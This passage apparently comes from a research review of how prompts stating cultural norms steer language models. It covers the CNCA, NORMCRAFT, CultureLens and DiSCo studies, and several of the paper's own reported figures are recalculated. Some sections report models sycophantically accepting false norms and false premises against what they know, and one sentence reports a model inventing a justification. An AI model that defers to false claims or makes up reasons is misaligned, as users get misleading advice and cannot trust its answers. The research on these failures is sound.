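Here *a*ᵢ is the number of the option that most people in the country chose for question *i*, *r*ᵢ is the number the model chose, and *D* is the largest possible distance. On a single four-option question where most people chose 1 and the model chose 2, the score would be 100 × (1 − 1/3), or about 67. Squaring gives more weight to questions with more options, since a four-option question can add as much as 9 to the sum and a two-option question only 1.

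The three main models had all learned step-by-step reasoning from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives their average scores over the 18 countries.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the country | 61.22 | 64.13 | 65.55 |
| Survey exemplars | 60.38 | 62.05 | 67.21 |
| Norms written from the topic alone | 61.19 | 64.77 | 66.40 |
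| Norms written from the most common answers | 61.66 | 65.80 | 68.24 |
| Norms written from all answers, ranked | 61.11 | 64.12 | 65.94 |

Norms based on the most common answers raised the scores by 0.44, 1.67 and 2.69 points. These gains are easier to judge as reductions in total squared error of roughly 2%, 9% and 15%, because *D* cancels out. The two larger gains were statistically significant.

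Exemplars lowered the scores of the two smaller models, by 0.84 and 2.08 points, and raised the largest model's by 1.66. This fits the idea that exemplars leave more for the model to work out. Norms based on ranked answers helped less than norms based on the most common answer alone, even though rankings contain more information, perhaps because the score depends only on the most common answer.

A larger model might gain more from norms because it writes better ones or because it uses them better. One experiment separated these explanations by giving models norms that other models had written. With norms from the 7B model, the 14B model scored 67.23, a gain of 1.68 points. The 7B model gained only 0.44 from its own norms, so most of the 14B model's advantage came from using norms better. Writing them better added about one more point. The 7B model also improved when it received norms from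 the larger models.

*Reasoning Shapes Alignment* attributes the pattern to reasoning ability, but its evidence for this is thin. The three models differ in more than size. The 7B model started as a mathematics model, the 8B model comes from another family, and the study does not test the reasoning of any of them. It does compare two reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same size, all using norms from the 14B model:

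| Model | Without norms | With norms | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 64.13 | 65.60 | +1.47 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 62.96 | 64.10 | +1.14 |
| Qwen 14B, reasoning | 65.55 | 68.24 | +2.69 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary | 66.56 | 68.86 | +2.30 |

Reasoning training added less than 0.4 points to the gain in either pair, while the Qwen models gained over a point more than the Llama models. The highest-scoring model had no reasoning training.

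The study has no third pair because the researchers could not extract valid answers from the ordinary counterpart of the 7B model, which they attributed to poor instruction following. This is the study's clearest example of instruction following determining a result, and it appears only in a footnote.

The researchers also tried to train the norms into the 14B model. They gave the model a survey question with its norm and let it generate reasoning up to 100 times until it reached the majority's answer. They then fine-tuned it on the reasoning and the answer, leaving the norm out of the prompt. This raised the score by 1.18 points. Further training to favor correct answers over incorrect ones brought the gain to 1.35 points, about half the gain from stating the norms in the prompt. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised the score by 0.44 points, and including reasoning written without the norms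 brought that gain to 0.65.

For example, when asked to answer as an American whether it would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, the original model reasoned from compassion and did not object. After training, it cited American norms about health and community safety and gave the majority's answer. The trained model also had the best average on a second test, which covers Hofstede's six scales.

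### One norm writer for fourteen models

In NORMCRAFT, Zhang and colleagues separated writing norms from using them. They took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenes in which someone has yet to act, follows the norm, or breaks it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to recover the norm from the scene. The fine-tuned model wrote norms for the SafeWorld questions, and 14 other models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters used them in their answers.

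Zhang and colleagues define coverage as the share of answers with at least one claim that matches the documented norm. Coverage rose for all 14 models, by 13.5 to 36.4 points. The table shows three of the Qwen3.5 models. Its lowest and highest coverage figures are calculated from the gains that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model | Coverage without norms | Coverage with norms | Gain | Share of misses corrected |
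|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 29.2 | 65.6 | +36.4 | 51% |
| 4B | 52.4 | 76.8 | +24.4 | 51% |
| 27B | 65.4 | 78.9 | +13.5 | 39% |

The smallest model gained the most points, largely because it had missed the norm most often. Its gain as a share of its misses was no larger than the 4B model's. Among Google's Gemma models, the mid-sized 4B gained the most at 28.0 points, compared with 24.6 for the 1B and 17.6 for the 27B.

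When given the norms, the 0.8B model matched the documented norm about as often as the 27B model did without them. But the 9B generator also has to run for every question, so the 0.8B model isn't a low-compute replacement for the 27B model.

Training the generator may not have been necessary. By the judge model's scoring, an untrained Qwen3.5-9B with three exemplars in its prompt reached 74.1% coverage, against 76.8% for the trained generator. Human raters slightly preferred the untrained version, 75% to 73%, but the difference could be anywhere from 14 points in its favour to 10 points against it, so their ratings show no clear advantage for either.

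Adding retrieved norms lowered scores on SafeWorld, as it had on CultureBank. The 4B model's coverage fell from 52.4% to 50.9% with one search method and to 49.1% with the other. Across three tests and five measures, all ten results with retrieval were lower than those without it, although some differences were tiny.

The prompts also included a warning that the retrieved text might be wrong and an instruction to use it only where relevant. The 4B model apparently did not follow this instruction reliably, so developers who use retrieval should filter out weak matches before they reach the prompt.

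### Why larger models gained more in one study and less in the other

One difference between CNCA and NORMCRAFT is who wrote the norms. In the main CNCA test, each model used norms it had written, so the weakest model also had the weakest norms. NORMCRAFT gave every model norms from the same generator. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 14B model in CNCA still gained almost four times as much as the 7B model when both used the 7B model's norms.

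The models' existing knowledge explains more of the difference in their gains than their ability to follow instructions does. On SafeWorld, the 27B model already mentioned the documented norm in 65% of its answers and the 0.8B model in only 29%, so the smaller model had much more room to improve. The CNCA models started within about four points of each other.

The scores also measure different skills. An answer counts toward coverage if one claim matches the norm, so a small model can succeed by repeating the norm it has just received, even if it adds two false ones. A stricter measure, the average share of an answer's claims that match, rose by 12.4 to 26.4 points, so the improvement didn't come only from adding claims, but repeating the norm raises this measure too. Repetition doesn't help in CNCA, where the model has to apply a general statement about American religion, for example, to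 a question that the norm's writer never saw, and then return a number.

NORMCRAFT's multiple-choice results seem to contradict this account. On 2,315 social studies questions, the 0.8B model improved from 67.9% to 84.1%, while the 27B model fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. However, the generator received each question and its options before it wrote the norms. Its prompt prohibited choosing an answer, but a relevant norm could still make the right option obvious.

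Small models therefore seem able to use a norm written for the question at hand. Applying a general norm to a new question seems to require a more capable model, although CNCA's three mismatched models are limited evidence for this.

### How many low scores are format failures?

Zhang and colleagues report one case in which formatting would have hidden all of a model's cultural knowledge. In an early run with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the norm writer, the model wrapped all 1,383 of its outputs in code fences, the marks that programmers put around code. The researchers' software rejected every output, so the answering model had to work without norms. Once they removed the fences, Haiku's norms gave 82.4% coverage on SafeWorld, close to the 84.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Without that fix, coverage would have been 52.4%, the same as with no norms.

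Fine-tuning can create this kind of failure. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 4B model to write open-ended advice, its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 94.0% to 83.5%. They attribute the drop mainly to answers in the wrong format.

Format failures may also explain much of the drop in coverage on CultureBank, from 81.3% to 67.7%, with norms from the untrained 9B generator. Unusable output scored zero on CultureBank, whereas on SafeWorld the model answered without norms when the output was unusable. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. If usable norms had left coverage unchanged, unusable output in 17% of cases would account for the whole drop.

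A rough check is possible because Zhang and colleagues also scored how similar the generated norms were to the documented ones, again giving unusable output zero. The untrained generator averaged 0.779 and the trained one 0.874. If their usable norms were equally similar to the documented ones, about 11% more of the untrained generator's output was unusable, which would explain about two thirds of the drop. The smallest generator, with 0.8 billion parameters, fits this pattern. Training left its coverage at 63.1% on SafeWorld but raised it from 27.6% to 76.9% on CultureBank, where unusable output lowered scores so much.

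For the other studies, even a rough estimate is impossible. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* gives no count of unreadable answers for the models it kept, and neither does STEER-BENCH. The problem affects larger models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no usable answer to 21% of the questions that Wedgwood and colleagues asked it. Researchers could easily show how much unreadable answers affect the results by publishing two scores, one for all answers and one for readable answers only.

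### Can instruction tuning make a model harder to steer?

Instruction tuning makes a model more likely to follow the instructions in a prompt, but it may weaken the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) examines in-context steerability, or how well a model adapts its output to new information in the prompt, and reports that current instruction-tuned models struggle with it. The paper compares these models with their base models and with models trained with spectrum tuning, a new method that aims to preserve the full range of plausible answers.

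Spectrum tuning mostly preserved an ability that the base models already had. On multiple-choice tasks that the tuning had not covered, spectrum-tuned models matched their base models' accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, did better in 3 and did worse in 2. On free-text tasks, they matched the base models in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1.

Instruction tuning also made the Gemma and Qwen models less well calibrated in all ten comparisons: the probabilities they gave their answers were a poorer guide to how often those answers were right. This matters when people in a culture disagree. If 60% of people in a country choose one answer and 40% another, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer misrepresents the country, even if that is the majority's answer.

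These findings are compatible with the high scores instruction-tuned models achieve when a prompt states a norm. A stated norm is close to an instruction, while exemplars leave the model to infer the pattern, so instruction tuning could improve the use of stated norms while weakening the use of exemplars. CNCA offers only partial support for this explanation, because exemplars hurt two of its models but helped the third, and all three had been through several kinds of training.

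*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) also links a loss of in-context steerability to post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes instruction tuning. It too uses stated viewpoints. Each prompt contains a principle about a cultural value, an instruction to answer as though the model had long held that view, and a warning that an answer contradicting the principle is wrong. In the open-ended version, the model may not quote, restate or define the principle, so it cannot score well by repeating the prompt, as a model could in the tests by Arif and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. In a separate recognition test, the model chooses which of two responses better matches the principle. Comparing the two tests can show whether a model that fails to write from a viewpoint can still recognise what that viewpoint implies.

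## What happens when the norm in the prompt is wrong?

Models that follow true norms well also tend to follow false ones. If a developer copies a line from an unreliable travel site saying that Indonesians open gifts immediately, a model may advise the host to open a gift right away, even if it would have given the right advice without that line. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, meaning that the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

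### Worse than no information

Arif and colleagues tested this in CultureLens by naming a country in the prompt and then stating a norm that contradicted the documented one. When the models wrote their own advice, only 17.6% of Llama's answers, 16.2% of Gemma's and 42.9% of Qwen's aligned with the documented norm. These scores were 9 to 26 percentage points lower than when the same models received no cultural information. Adding the false norm also lowered every model's score in all 75 countries compared with naming only the country.

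In the forced-choice test, the models picked the right option 36.0%, 29.1% and 44.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. But the system prompt for this test included an explicit instruction to use any cultural context provided, so the models were partly following that instruction when they chose the wrong option. They also usually followed the false norm in the open-ended test, which had no system prompt.

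A judge model then checked the open-ended answers again, this time against the false norm instead of the documented one. Llama and Gemma followed the false norm without expressing doubt in 70% and 73% of their answers, and Qwen in 47%. Fewer than one answer in ten followed it but expressed doubt. For example, when the prompt named only Sweden, Llama correctly answered that declining a second helping is polite there, but when the prompt stated the opposite, it answered that declining is impolite. In forced choices, Llama's answers sometimes included a made-up reason, such as that an Irish host stays serious after a guest's mishap to avoid drawing attention to the mishap.

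Qwen's answers were clearer about where the norm came from. Of 15 sampled answers that followed a false norm, 12 attributed it to the prompt, and 5 also described the real custom. One answer, about authority in an Egyptian family, included the words "your prompt explicitly overrides this general cultural norm". Reading the prompt this way is defensible, because a prompt can describe an unusual family, just as a maths problem can set an unrealistic price for apples. The scoring counts such answers as failures, so it probably overstates how often Qwen was wrong about a country.

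Llama and Gemma did not follow true norms much more often than false ones. When a true norm contradicted the answer a model would have given without it, Llama, Gemma and Qwen each switched to the norm about 85% of the time. When a false norm contradicted the model's answer, Llama switched 74% of the time, Gemma 77% and Qwen 49%. Much of Llama's and Gemma's success with true norms therefore comes from following whatever the prompt states.

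### Was the right answer missing or overridden?

Arif and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out whether the models had never learned the real norm or the false norm in the prompt had overridden it.

A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers (32 in Llama, 48 in Gemma and 64 in Qwen). Each layer updates the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position use information from earlier positions, which is how a norm in the prompt can influence the answer later.

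The researchers first trained a probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from these numbers. Using the language model's state just before the answer began, the probe predicted whether the model would resist the false norm, meaning that its answer would match the documented one. The probe's score is the probability that it rates resistance as more likely in a case where the model resisted than in one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen, while a similar predictor that used only the words of the prompt scored between 0.65 and 0.68. The models' response to the norm was therefore largely predictable before they began to answer.

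A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In Qwen, one internal feature predicted resistance with a score of at least 0.83, but switching it on during the answer raised resistance only from 46.2% to 49.5%. To find out what causes a model to follow a norm, researchers have to change the information that reaches the answer.

Arif and colleagues left the false norm in the prompt but blocked Llama and Gemma from attending to its words when answering. In a sample of 400 situations, this raised Llama's share of aligned answers from 18.0% to 58.0% and Gemma's from 14.2% to 66.5%. With no norm in the prompt, the models scored 58.8% and 68.0% on the same situations, so blocking attention removed almost all of the false norm's effect.

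Most of that effect passed through a few middle layers. Blocking the norm only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama produced 73% of the full improvement, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma produced 86%. Blocking an equally wide band of later layers did almost nothing. In Llama, eight of the middle band's 128 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, accounted for nearly all of its effect. In Gemma, the effect was spread more widely.

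Qwen's architecture doesn't allow this kind of blocking, so the researchers erased the norm instead. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states at the norm's words with the average state of the text describing the situation. Erasing a false norm before layer 24 raised Qwen's share of aligned answers from 47.0% to 76.5%, while erasing it after layer 36 raised it only to 54.5%. In all three models, true and false norms took effect at about the same depth. The models seem to process a stated norm the same way whether or not it is correct.

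For each model, the researchers then separated the situations it had answered correctly when given only the country from those it had not. The table gives the percentage of aligned answers when the prompt contained a false norm. "Erased" means erased before the middle layers.

| Answer from the country alone | False norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Left in place | 25.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
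| Correct | Blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 | not possible |
| Correct | Erased | 84.7 | 86.0 | 93.4 |
| Incorrect | Left in place | 7.3 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Blocked in all layers | 13.9 | 25.8 | not possible |
| Incorrect | Erased | 27.3 | 30.5 | 22.9 |

The false norm overrode what the models had learned about a custom without erasing it. Removing the norm's influence usually restored the right answer if the models had learned the custom, but otherwise there was little to restore.

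This result is not very surprising, because a prompt can't change a model's weights, and blocking the norm leaves something close to the country-only prompt, which the model had already answered correctly. But the experiment does show that the false norm hadn't disrupted how the model processed the rest of the prompt. It also suggests that teaching a model more about each country won't solve the problem unless the model also learns to give less weight to doubtful claims.

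The models did register some mismatch between the norm and the country. To isolate it, the researchers calculated:

interaction = state with both − state with country only − state with norm only + state with neither

The interaction between country and norm would be zero if their effects simply added up. In the early layers, this interaction was nearly identical for true and false norms, but it clearly differed by the middle layers. The difference predicted resistance fairly well in Qwen, with a score of 0.73, but barely at all in Llama and Gemma, which both scored 0.58. Llama and Gemma represented the conflict, but it had little effect on their output.

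### The same claim from a guide or a friend

How a prompt presents a false norm can matter more than the choice of model. Arif and colleagues changed only the text around each norm, using 400 situations for Llama and Gemma and 200 for Qwen. The table gives the percentage of aligned answers.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "According to a guide to local customs" | 6.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
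| Stated plainly after the country | 18.0 | 15.2 | 48.0 |
| "Someone told me this" | 30.5 | 45.0 | 86.0 |
| Stated plainly before the country | 38.8 | 43.5 | 80.5 |
| Followed by "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2 | 59.5 | 91.0 |

Qwen followed a wrong norm less often than the other models when the prompt stated it without a source, but just as often when the prompt attributed it to a guide.

The order may matter because a norm stated after "This interaction takes place in Thailand" reads as a fact about Thailand. Leaving out the country had a similar effect on two models, raising the share of aligned answers from 17.9% to 28.4% for Llama and from 17.1% to 25.7% for Gemma. It made almost no difference for Qwen.

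This test can't show that presenting a norm as hearsay or doubting it is a remedy, because every norm in the test was false and doubt always pointed toward the right answer. Doubt also suggested what that answer was. If the user doubts that Indonesians open gifts immediately, the obvious alternative is that they wait. This may be why Qwen did better when given a doubted false norm (91%) than when given only the country (about 75%). Doubt could also make a model reject a true norm, which the test didn't cover.

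Larger models also respond to how well supported a claim seems. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6 and two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, factual multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than the user's own opinion. Telling them that the user would never see the answer made little difference, which suggests that pleasing the user isn't the main reason they follow such claims.

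Naming a source doesn't always make a claim more persuasive than stating it plainly. In tests with images and text, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-Mini gave in to 78.9% of false statements when they were stated plainly, 51.0% when they were attributed to an authority and 30.3% when they were presented as a belief. Gemini 3 Flash gave in less often, but the three kinds of statement ranked in the same order. These tests weren't about culture, and the models may have been more likely to read a plain statement as part of the question.

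### What this means for retrieved text

Retrieved text usually comes with a title or a web address, much like the norms credited to a guide in CultureLens. A model may therefore be especially likely to trust a retrieved page, even when the page is out of date or repeats a stereotype. Arif and colleagues tested only a short attribution, so the effect of a whole page could be larger or smaller.

Search doesn't reliably correct a user's mistake either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 accepted 64% of false premises in questions about the news, and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. The chatbots tended to take the user's version of events as fact, then look for information that fitted it. Similarly, a user who asks what to say while unwrapping a present in front of an Indonesian guest might get well-sourced advice on what to say, but no warning that Indonesians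 usually wait until the giver has left to open a present.

Retrieving several pages can help only if the model handles disagreements between them well. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on contradictions within the supplied text and found that the models still did not resolve them adequately.

Automatic fact-checking is also difficult for cultural claims. *JuICE* (2026), a test of how well models spot cultural errors, compared language-model judges with two systems that checked each claim against Wikipedia or Google Search. Both search-based systems did worse than the weakest judge. The Wikipedia version flagged claims just because it found no entry for them. The Google version missed errors where a real fact was used in the wrong place. For example, when an answer wrongly described *han* as specifically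 about mourning the dead, the Google version confirmed that *han* is a Korean concept of collective grief and missed the error. For now, developers should have someone who knows the culture check important norms before adding them to the prompt.

### Do larger models resist false norms?

The CultureLens results come from three open-weight models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and all the prompts were in English. The norms came from one source, the Cultural Atlas, so a "false" norm is one that contradicts the Atlas's profile of the country. Some norms labeled false may be true of particular regions or generations.

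*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on 21 models, many of them much larger. GPT-5.5 wrote statements that attributed each of 2,348 norms from 49 countries to another country in the same region. The models then judged whether each statement was accurate. A response failed if it accepted the statement or corrected it with more wrong information. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 71%, with GPT-5.4 at 52.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 51.4%.

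These rates are hard to interpret. Neighbouring countries often share customs, so some of the supposedly false statements may be true. A model that guessed between "accurate" and "inaccurate" would also fail about half the time. The test included no statements that were meant to be true, so it can't show whether the models could tell true statements from false ones. However, the models failed only 2% to 17% of the time when a statement presented a local norm as a rule for everyone. They can evidently reject a cultural claim when its error is obvious enough.

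Other tests of larger models give very different results. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a small set of simple questions with false premises, which recent models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never accepted. The paper takes this as a sign that the questions were too easy. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, which included both right and wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Results from one large model are therefore a poor guide to another, and developers need to test their chosen model on both true and false norms.

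### Training models to resist

Arif and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the models on 5,984 situations from 67 countries. They kept eight other countries, including Indonesia, for testing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the documented norms and wrote the target answers. One version of each model was trained only on prompts that named the country. A second version was also trained on prompts with values, true norms and contradictory norms, and its target answers corrected the false claims before giving advice.

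The table gives the percentage of aligned answers on new situations from the 67 countries.

| Model and training | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 58.6 | 93.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama, country prompts | 70.4 | 99.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama, with false norms added | 70.1 | 86.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, no extra training | 63.9 | 93.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemma, country prompts | 73.9 | 99.8 | 4.0 |
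| Gemma, with false norms added | 71.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 73.7 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen, country prompts | 78.2 | 100.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen, with false norms added | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |

Training on country prompts alone improved the models' advice when the prompt named only the country, but made them much worse at resisting false norms. This may be because the target answers state a custom as fact and then build advice on it, and a model can easily do the same with a false norm.

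Adding contradictory norms to the training raised resistance to 85–93%, including for the eight countries left out of training. It also lowered alignment under true norms by 5 to 7 percentage points compared with the original models.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the norms in the prompt are wrong. Suppose a share *f* of them is false. On the 67 countries, Llama's expected scores are:

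original = 93.3 − 76.0*f*

trained = 86.9 − 1.5*f*

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the trained version does better when *f* is above about 7% for Gemma and about 9% for Qwen. A developer with a carefully checked list of norms might therefore be better off with the original model, while one who relies on open web search might prefer the trained version.

The trained models may not be checking each norm against the country, though. With the country removed from the prompt, the trained Llama still resisted 80.4% of false norms and followed 80.0% of true ones. It may have learned what customs in the Cultural Atlas tend to be like, or how DeepSeek words a false norm. When the prompt contained no cultural information, its alignment rose from 43.1% to 63.6% after training, which supports the first explanation. Either would carry over to the eight new countries, but might not work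 on false claims from a blog or a user.

### When the model should listen

A model trained to distrust claims about customs can also ignore genuine personal requests. Arif and colleagues tested this with cases such as a host in Japan asking a guest to keep their shoes on. The guest should respect the request even though people in Japan usually take their shoes off. The original Llama recommended following the request in 74.9% of answers, but the version trained on false norms did so in 25.6%. Gemma fell from 83.7% to 36.0%, and Qwen from 84.1% to 21.0%.

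Adding 4,491 requests to Llama's training raised its score to 100%, and nearly all of its answers also mentioned the usual custom. Llama's resistance to false norms fell by only about three percentage points when the prompt named the country, but from 80.4% to 66.6% when it didn't. All the requests were genuine and took a similar form, so Llama may have learned to recognise that form. The researchers didn't test false claims presented as requests.

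Shapira and colleagues found a similar trade-off in large models on factual questions. Claude Opus 5 rarely adopted the user's suggestions, but it also adopted only 27% of the suggestions credited to a trustworthy source, half of which were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. System prompts meant to reduce agreement with the user also made the models less responsive to trustworthy sources. In two small open-weight models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. This made the models less likely to accept both the user's mistakes and valid corrections from reliable sources.

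Telling a model to disregard the user's assumptions does not reliably reduce sycophancy. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that such an instruction left it unchanged in some models and made it worse in others. Step-by-step reasoning that also considered the opposite assumption worked much better for most models. But this method pushed Claude Haiku, which already tended to go against the user's assumptions, even further against them.

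The hardest case is a person who describes a real custom that the country's profile leaves out or contradicts. If a user says that families in her town in Indonesia open presents as soon as they arrive, she is making a claim rather than a request, and it looks much like the false norm in CultureLens. Arif and colleagues warn that a resistant model could dismiss such a person, but their experiments don't measure how often this happens. Their training data also treats every contradiction of the Cultural Atlas as an error, so a model trained on it could learn to correct people who describe their own community more accurately than the profile does.

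## Do prompts work worse for cultures the model knows less well?

Prompts that name a place usually get worse results for cultures the model knows less well, but they don't necessarily have less effect there. Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCo*, conclude that such prompts widen the gap between well-known and little-known cultures, but in their figures the gap seems to narrow, though it stays large. Stating the norm itself could probably close most of the gap, although the evidence comes mainly from fairly well-documented countries.

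### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

A prompt can involve something unfamiliar in three ways. The training data may contain little about the culture, as it probably does about breakfast habits in Northern Nigeria. The norm may be far from the model's default even though the culture is well documented, as with many norms in Japan. Or the situation may be unlike anything in the prompt. For example, the prompt might say that Indonesians don't open presents in front of the giver, and a user might ask about a present that came by post from a friend who is watching on a video call.

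These problems need different remedies. If the model lacks a fact, the prompt needs to supply it. If the model falls back on its default, the prompt needs to include something that shifts it away from that default, such as the name of the country where the norm holds. In a new situation, the model has to infer whether the norm applies, and more facts about the culture may not help.

Researchers rarely know what a model's training data contained. They usually use a country's wealth, its language or the model's poor results to infer that the data included little about that country. None of these shows whether the model lacks information or the country's norms are unusual.

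### Early results for Iran and Kenya

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) asked eight models the same questions about the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya. The questions covered things local people take for granted, such as which side of a car the driver sits on or the colour of a traditional wedding dress. Guessing would score about 25%. In English, GPT-4 scored 81% for the United States, 85% for China and 81% for India, but only 44% for Iran and 53% for Kenya.

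Shen and colleagues attribute this to thin coverage in the training data, which is plausible, although they did not measure it. Distance from American habits can't easily explain it, because the answers to the questions vary between countries, and GPT-4 did as well on China and India as on the United States. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on China, India and the United States but slightly worse on Iran and Kenya.

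Asking in the local language gave mixed results. GPT-4's score for Iran rose to 51% in Farsi, while its score for Kenya fell to 45% in Swahili. Falcon-40B dropped from 42% to zero in Farsi because it couldn't follow instructions in that language, so that score doesn't measure its knowledge of Iran.

The models also treated the United States as the standard case. When given a fact that is true everywhere, such as that plants need potassium, and asked which of the five countries it was most likely to be true in, they chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya.

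### Four levels of context

All of those models are now old, but DiSCo found a similar pattern in six newer ones. Arora and colleagues started with BLEnD, an existing test of everyday knowledge, and used a language model to remove the country from each question. They kept 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Each question has four options, each from a different one of 12 cultures: Algeria, Assam, China, Ethiopia, Greece, Indonesia, Northern Nigeria, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Java.

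One question is what people usually have for breakfast. The options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom), and the models don't see which culture each comes from. The prompts add four levels of context:

| Level | Added to the question |
|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing |
| C1 | The user is located in West Java. |
| C2 | The same location, and a line saying that the user wants a locally appropriate, familiar choice |
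| C3 | One fact for each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java, but no location |

Each of the four cultures is the target in turn at C1 and C2. Every question also appears with its options in four different orders.

With no context, the models chose British or American options 35% of the time, adjusted for how often each culture appeared. They chose Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian options 3% of the time each, when equal shares would have been 8.3% per culture. When given the location, the models picked the target culture's option 43 to 57% of the time. The strongest cue, which added the request for a local choice, raised this to between 50 and 66%.

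### Signal Lift and the Prior Stickiness Index

Arora and colleagues introduce two measures. Compliance is the share of runs in which the model picks the target culture's option.

Signal Lift = compliance at C1 − default rate at C0

Prior Stickiness Index = 1 − compliance at C2

Suppose a model picks the West Javan option 20% of the time by default and 50% of the time once the prompt gives the location. The Signal Lift is 0.30. If adding the request raises compliance to 60%, the Prior Stickiness Index is 0.40.

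In the experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 picked the target 66.1% of the time at C2, so its index was 0.339. GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest index, at 0.504. Averaged over the six models, the index was 0.592 for Northern Nigeria, 0.515 for Ethiopia and 0.453 for Assam. A model that guessed at random would score 0.75, so the prompts had some effect even for Northern Nigeria.

The published Signal Lifts range from 0.25 to 0.37 for Northern Nigeria and from 0.44 to 0.58 for the United Kingdom, depending on the model. The calculation appears to mix two scales, so this gap may not mean that naming a well-known place has more effect. Compliance is based on a choice among four options, so a model that guesses would average 25%. The default rate seems to be a share among 12 cultures, which averages 8.3%.

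Multiplying a share by three puts it roughly on the compliance scale, so the United Kingdom's default share of 0.182 becomes a pick rate of about 55%. Adding the published lifts to 55% would give compliance of 99 to 113%. Most of that range is above 100%, which is impossible, so the published figures must have been based on the unmultiplied share of 0.182. The next table corrects for this, using the midpoint of each range.

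| | United Kingdom | Northern Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Default share among 12 cultures | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Published Signal Lift | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Compliance that this implies | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Default pick rate among four options | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Signal Lift on one scale | 0.15 | 0.25 |

On this estimate, naming Northern Nigeria changed the models' choices more than naming the United Kingdom did. That makes sense, because the models already chose the British option more than half the time, so that share had less room to increase. The estimate is rough, but both it and the published lifts, which are well above zero, contradict the paper's statement that a location "essentially fails" to steer models toward underrepresented cultures.

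### Did the gap between cultures widen?

Arora and colleagues also compare four high-resource cultures (the United Kingdom, the United States, South Korea and China) with three low-resource ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). They report that the gap between the groups was larger at C2 than at C0 in every model, rising from 0.122 to 0.176 for DeepSeek V3.2. They warn that a chatbot using such prompts would become more biased toward high-resource cultures.

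This comparison seems to have the same flaw. The paper defines the selection share only for prompts without a target, and the C2 figures make sense only as differences in compliance. The 12 cultures' compliance rates at C2 average about 0.60, so they total about 7.2. A gap of 0.176 in shares of that total would require the two groups' compliance rates to differ by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

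The table converts the C0 gaps to pick rates, again by multiplying by three.

| Model | Published gap at C0 | C0 gap in pick rates | Published gap at C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.122 | 0.37 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.122 | 0.37 | 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.110 | 0.33 | 0.180 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.097 | 0.29 | 0.151 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.104 | 0.31 | 0.189 |

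Measured in percentage points, the gap between high-resource and low-resource cultures shrank in every model, by between two fifths and nearly three fifths. With the prompt, the average pick rate rose from about 11% to 48% for low-resource cultures and from about 41% to 65% for high-resource ones. But the prompt corrected about the same share of misses in both groups, roughly two fifths.

A user in Ethiopia would still get a local answer less often than a user in Britain, which is a disadvantage. But a developer who removes the location from the prompt because of the published result would probably make that disadvantage worse.

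### Does a miss mean that the model resists?

Arora and colleagues interpret a miss at C2 as resistance, meaning that the model's default is too strong for the prompt to overcome. A miss could also mean that the model hasn't learned which option is local. A model that has never learned what people in West Java eat for breakfast can't follow the instruction, even if its default is weak.
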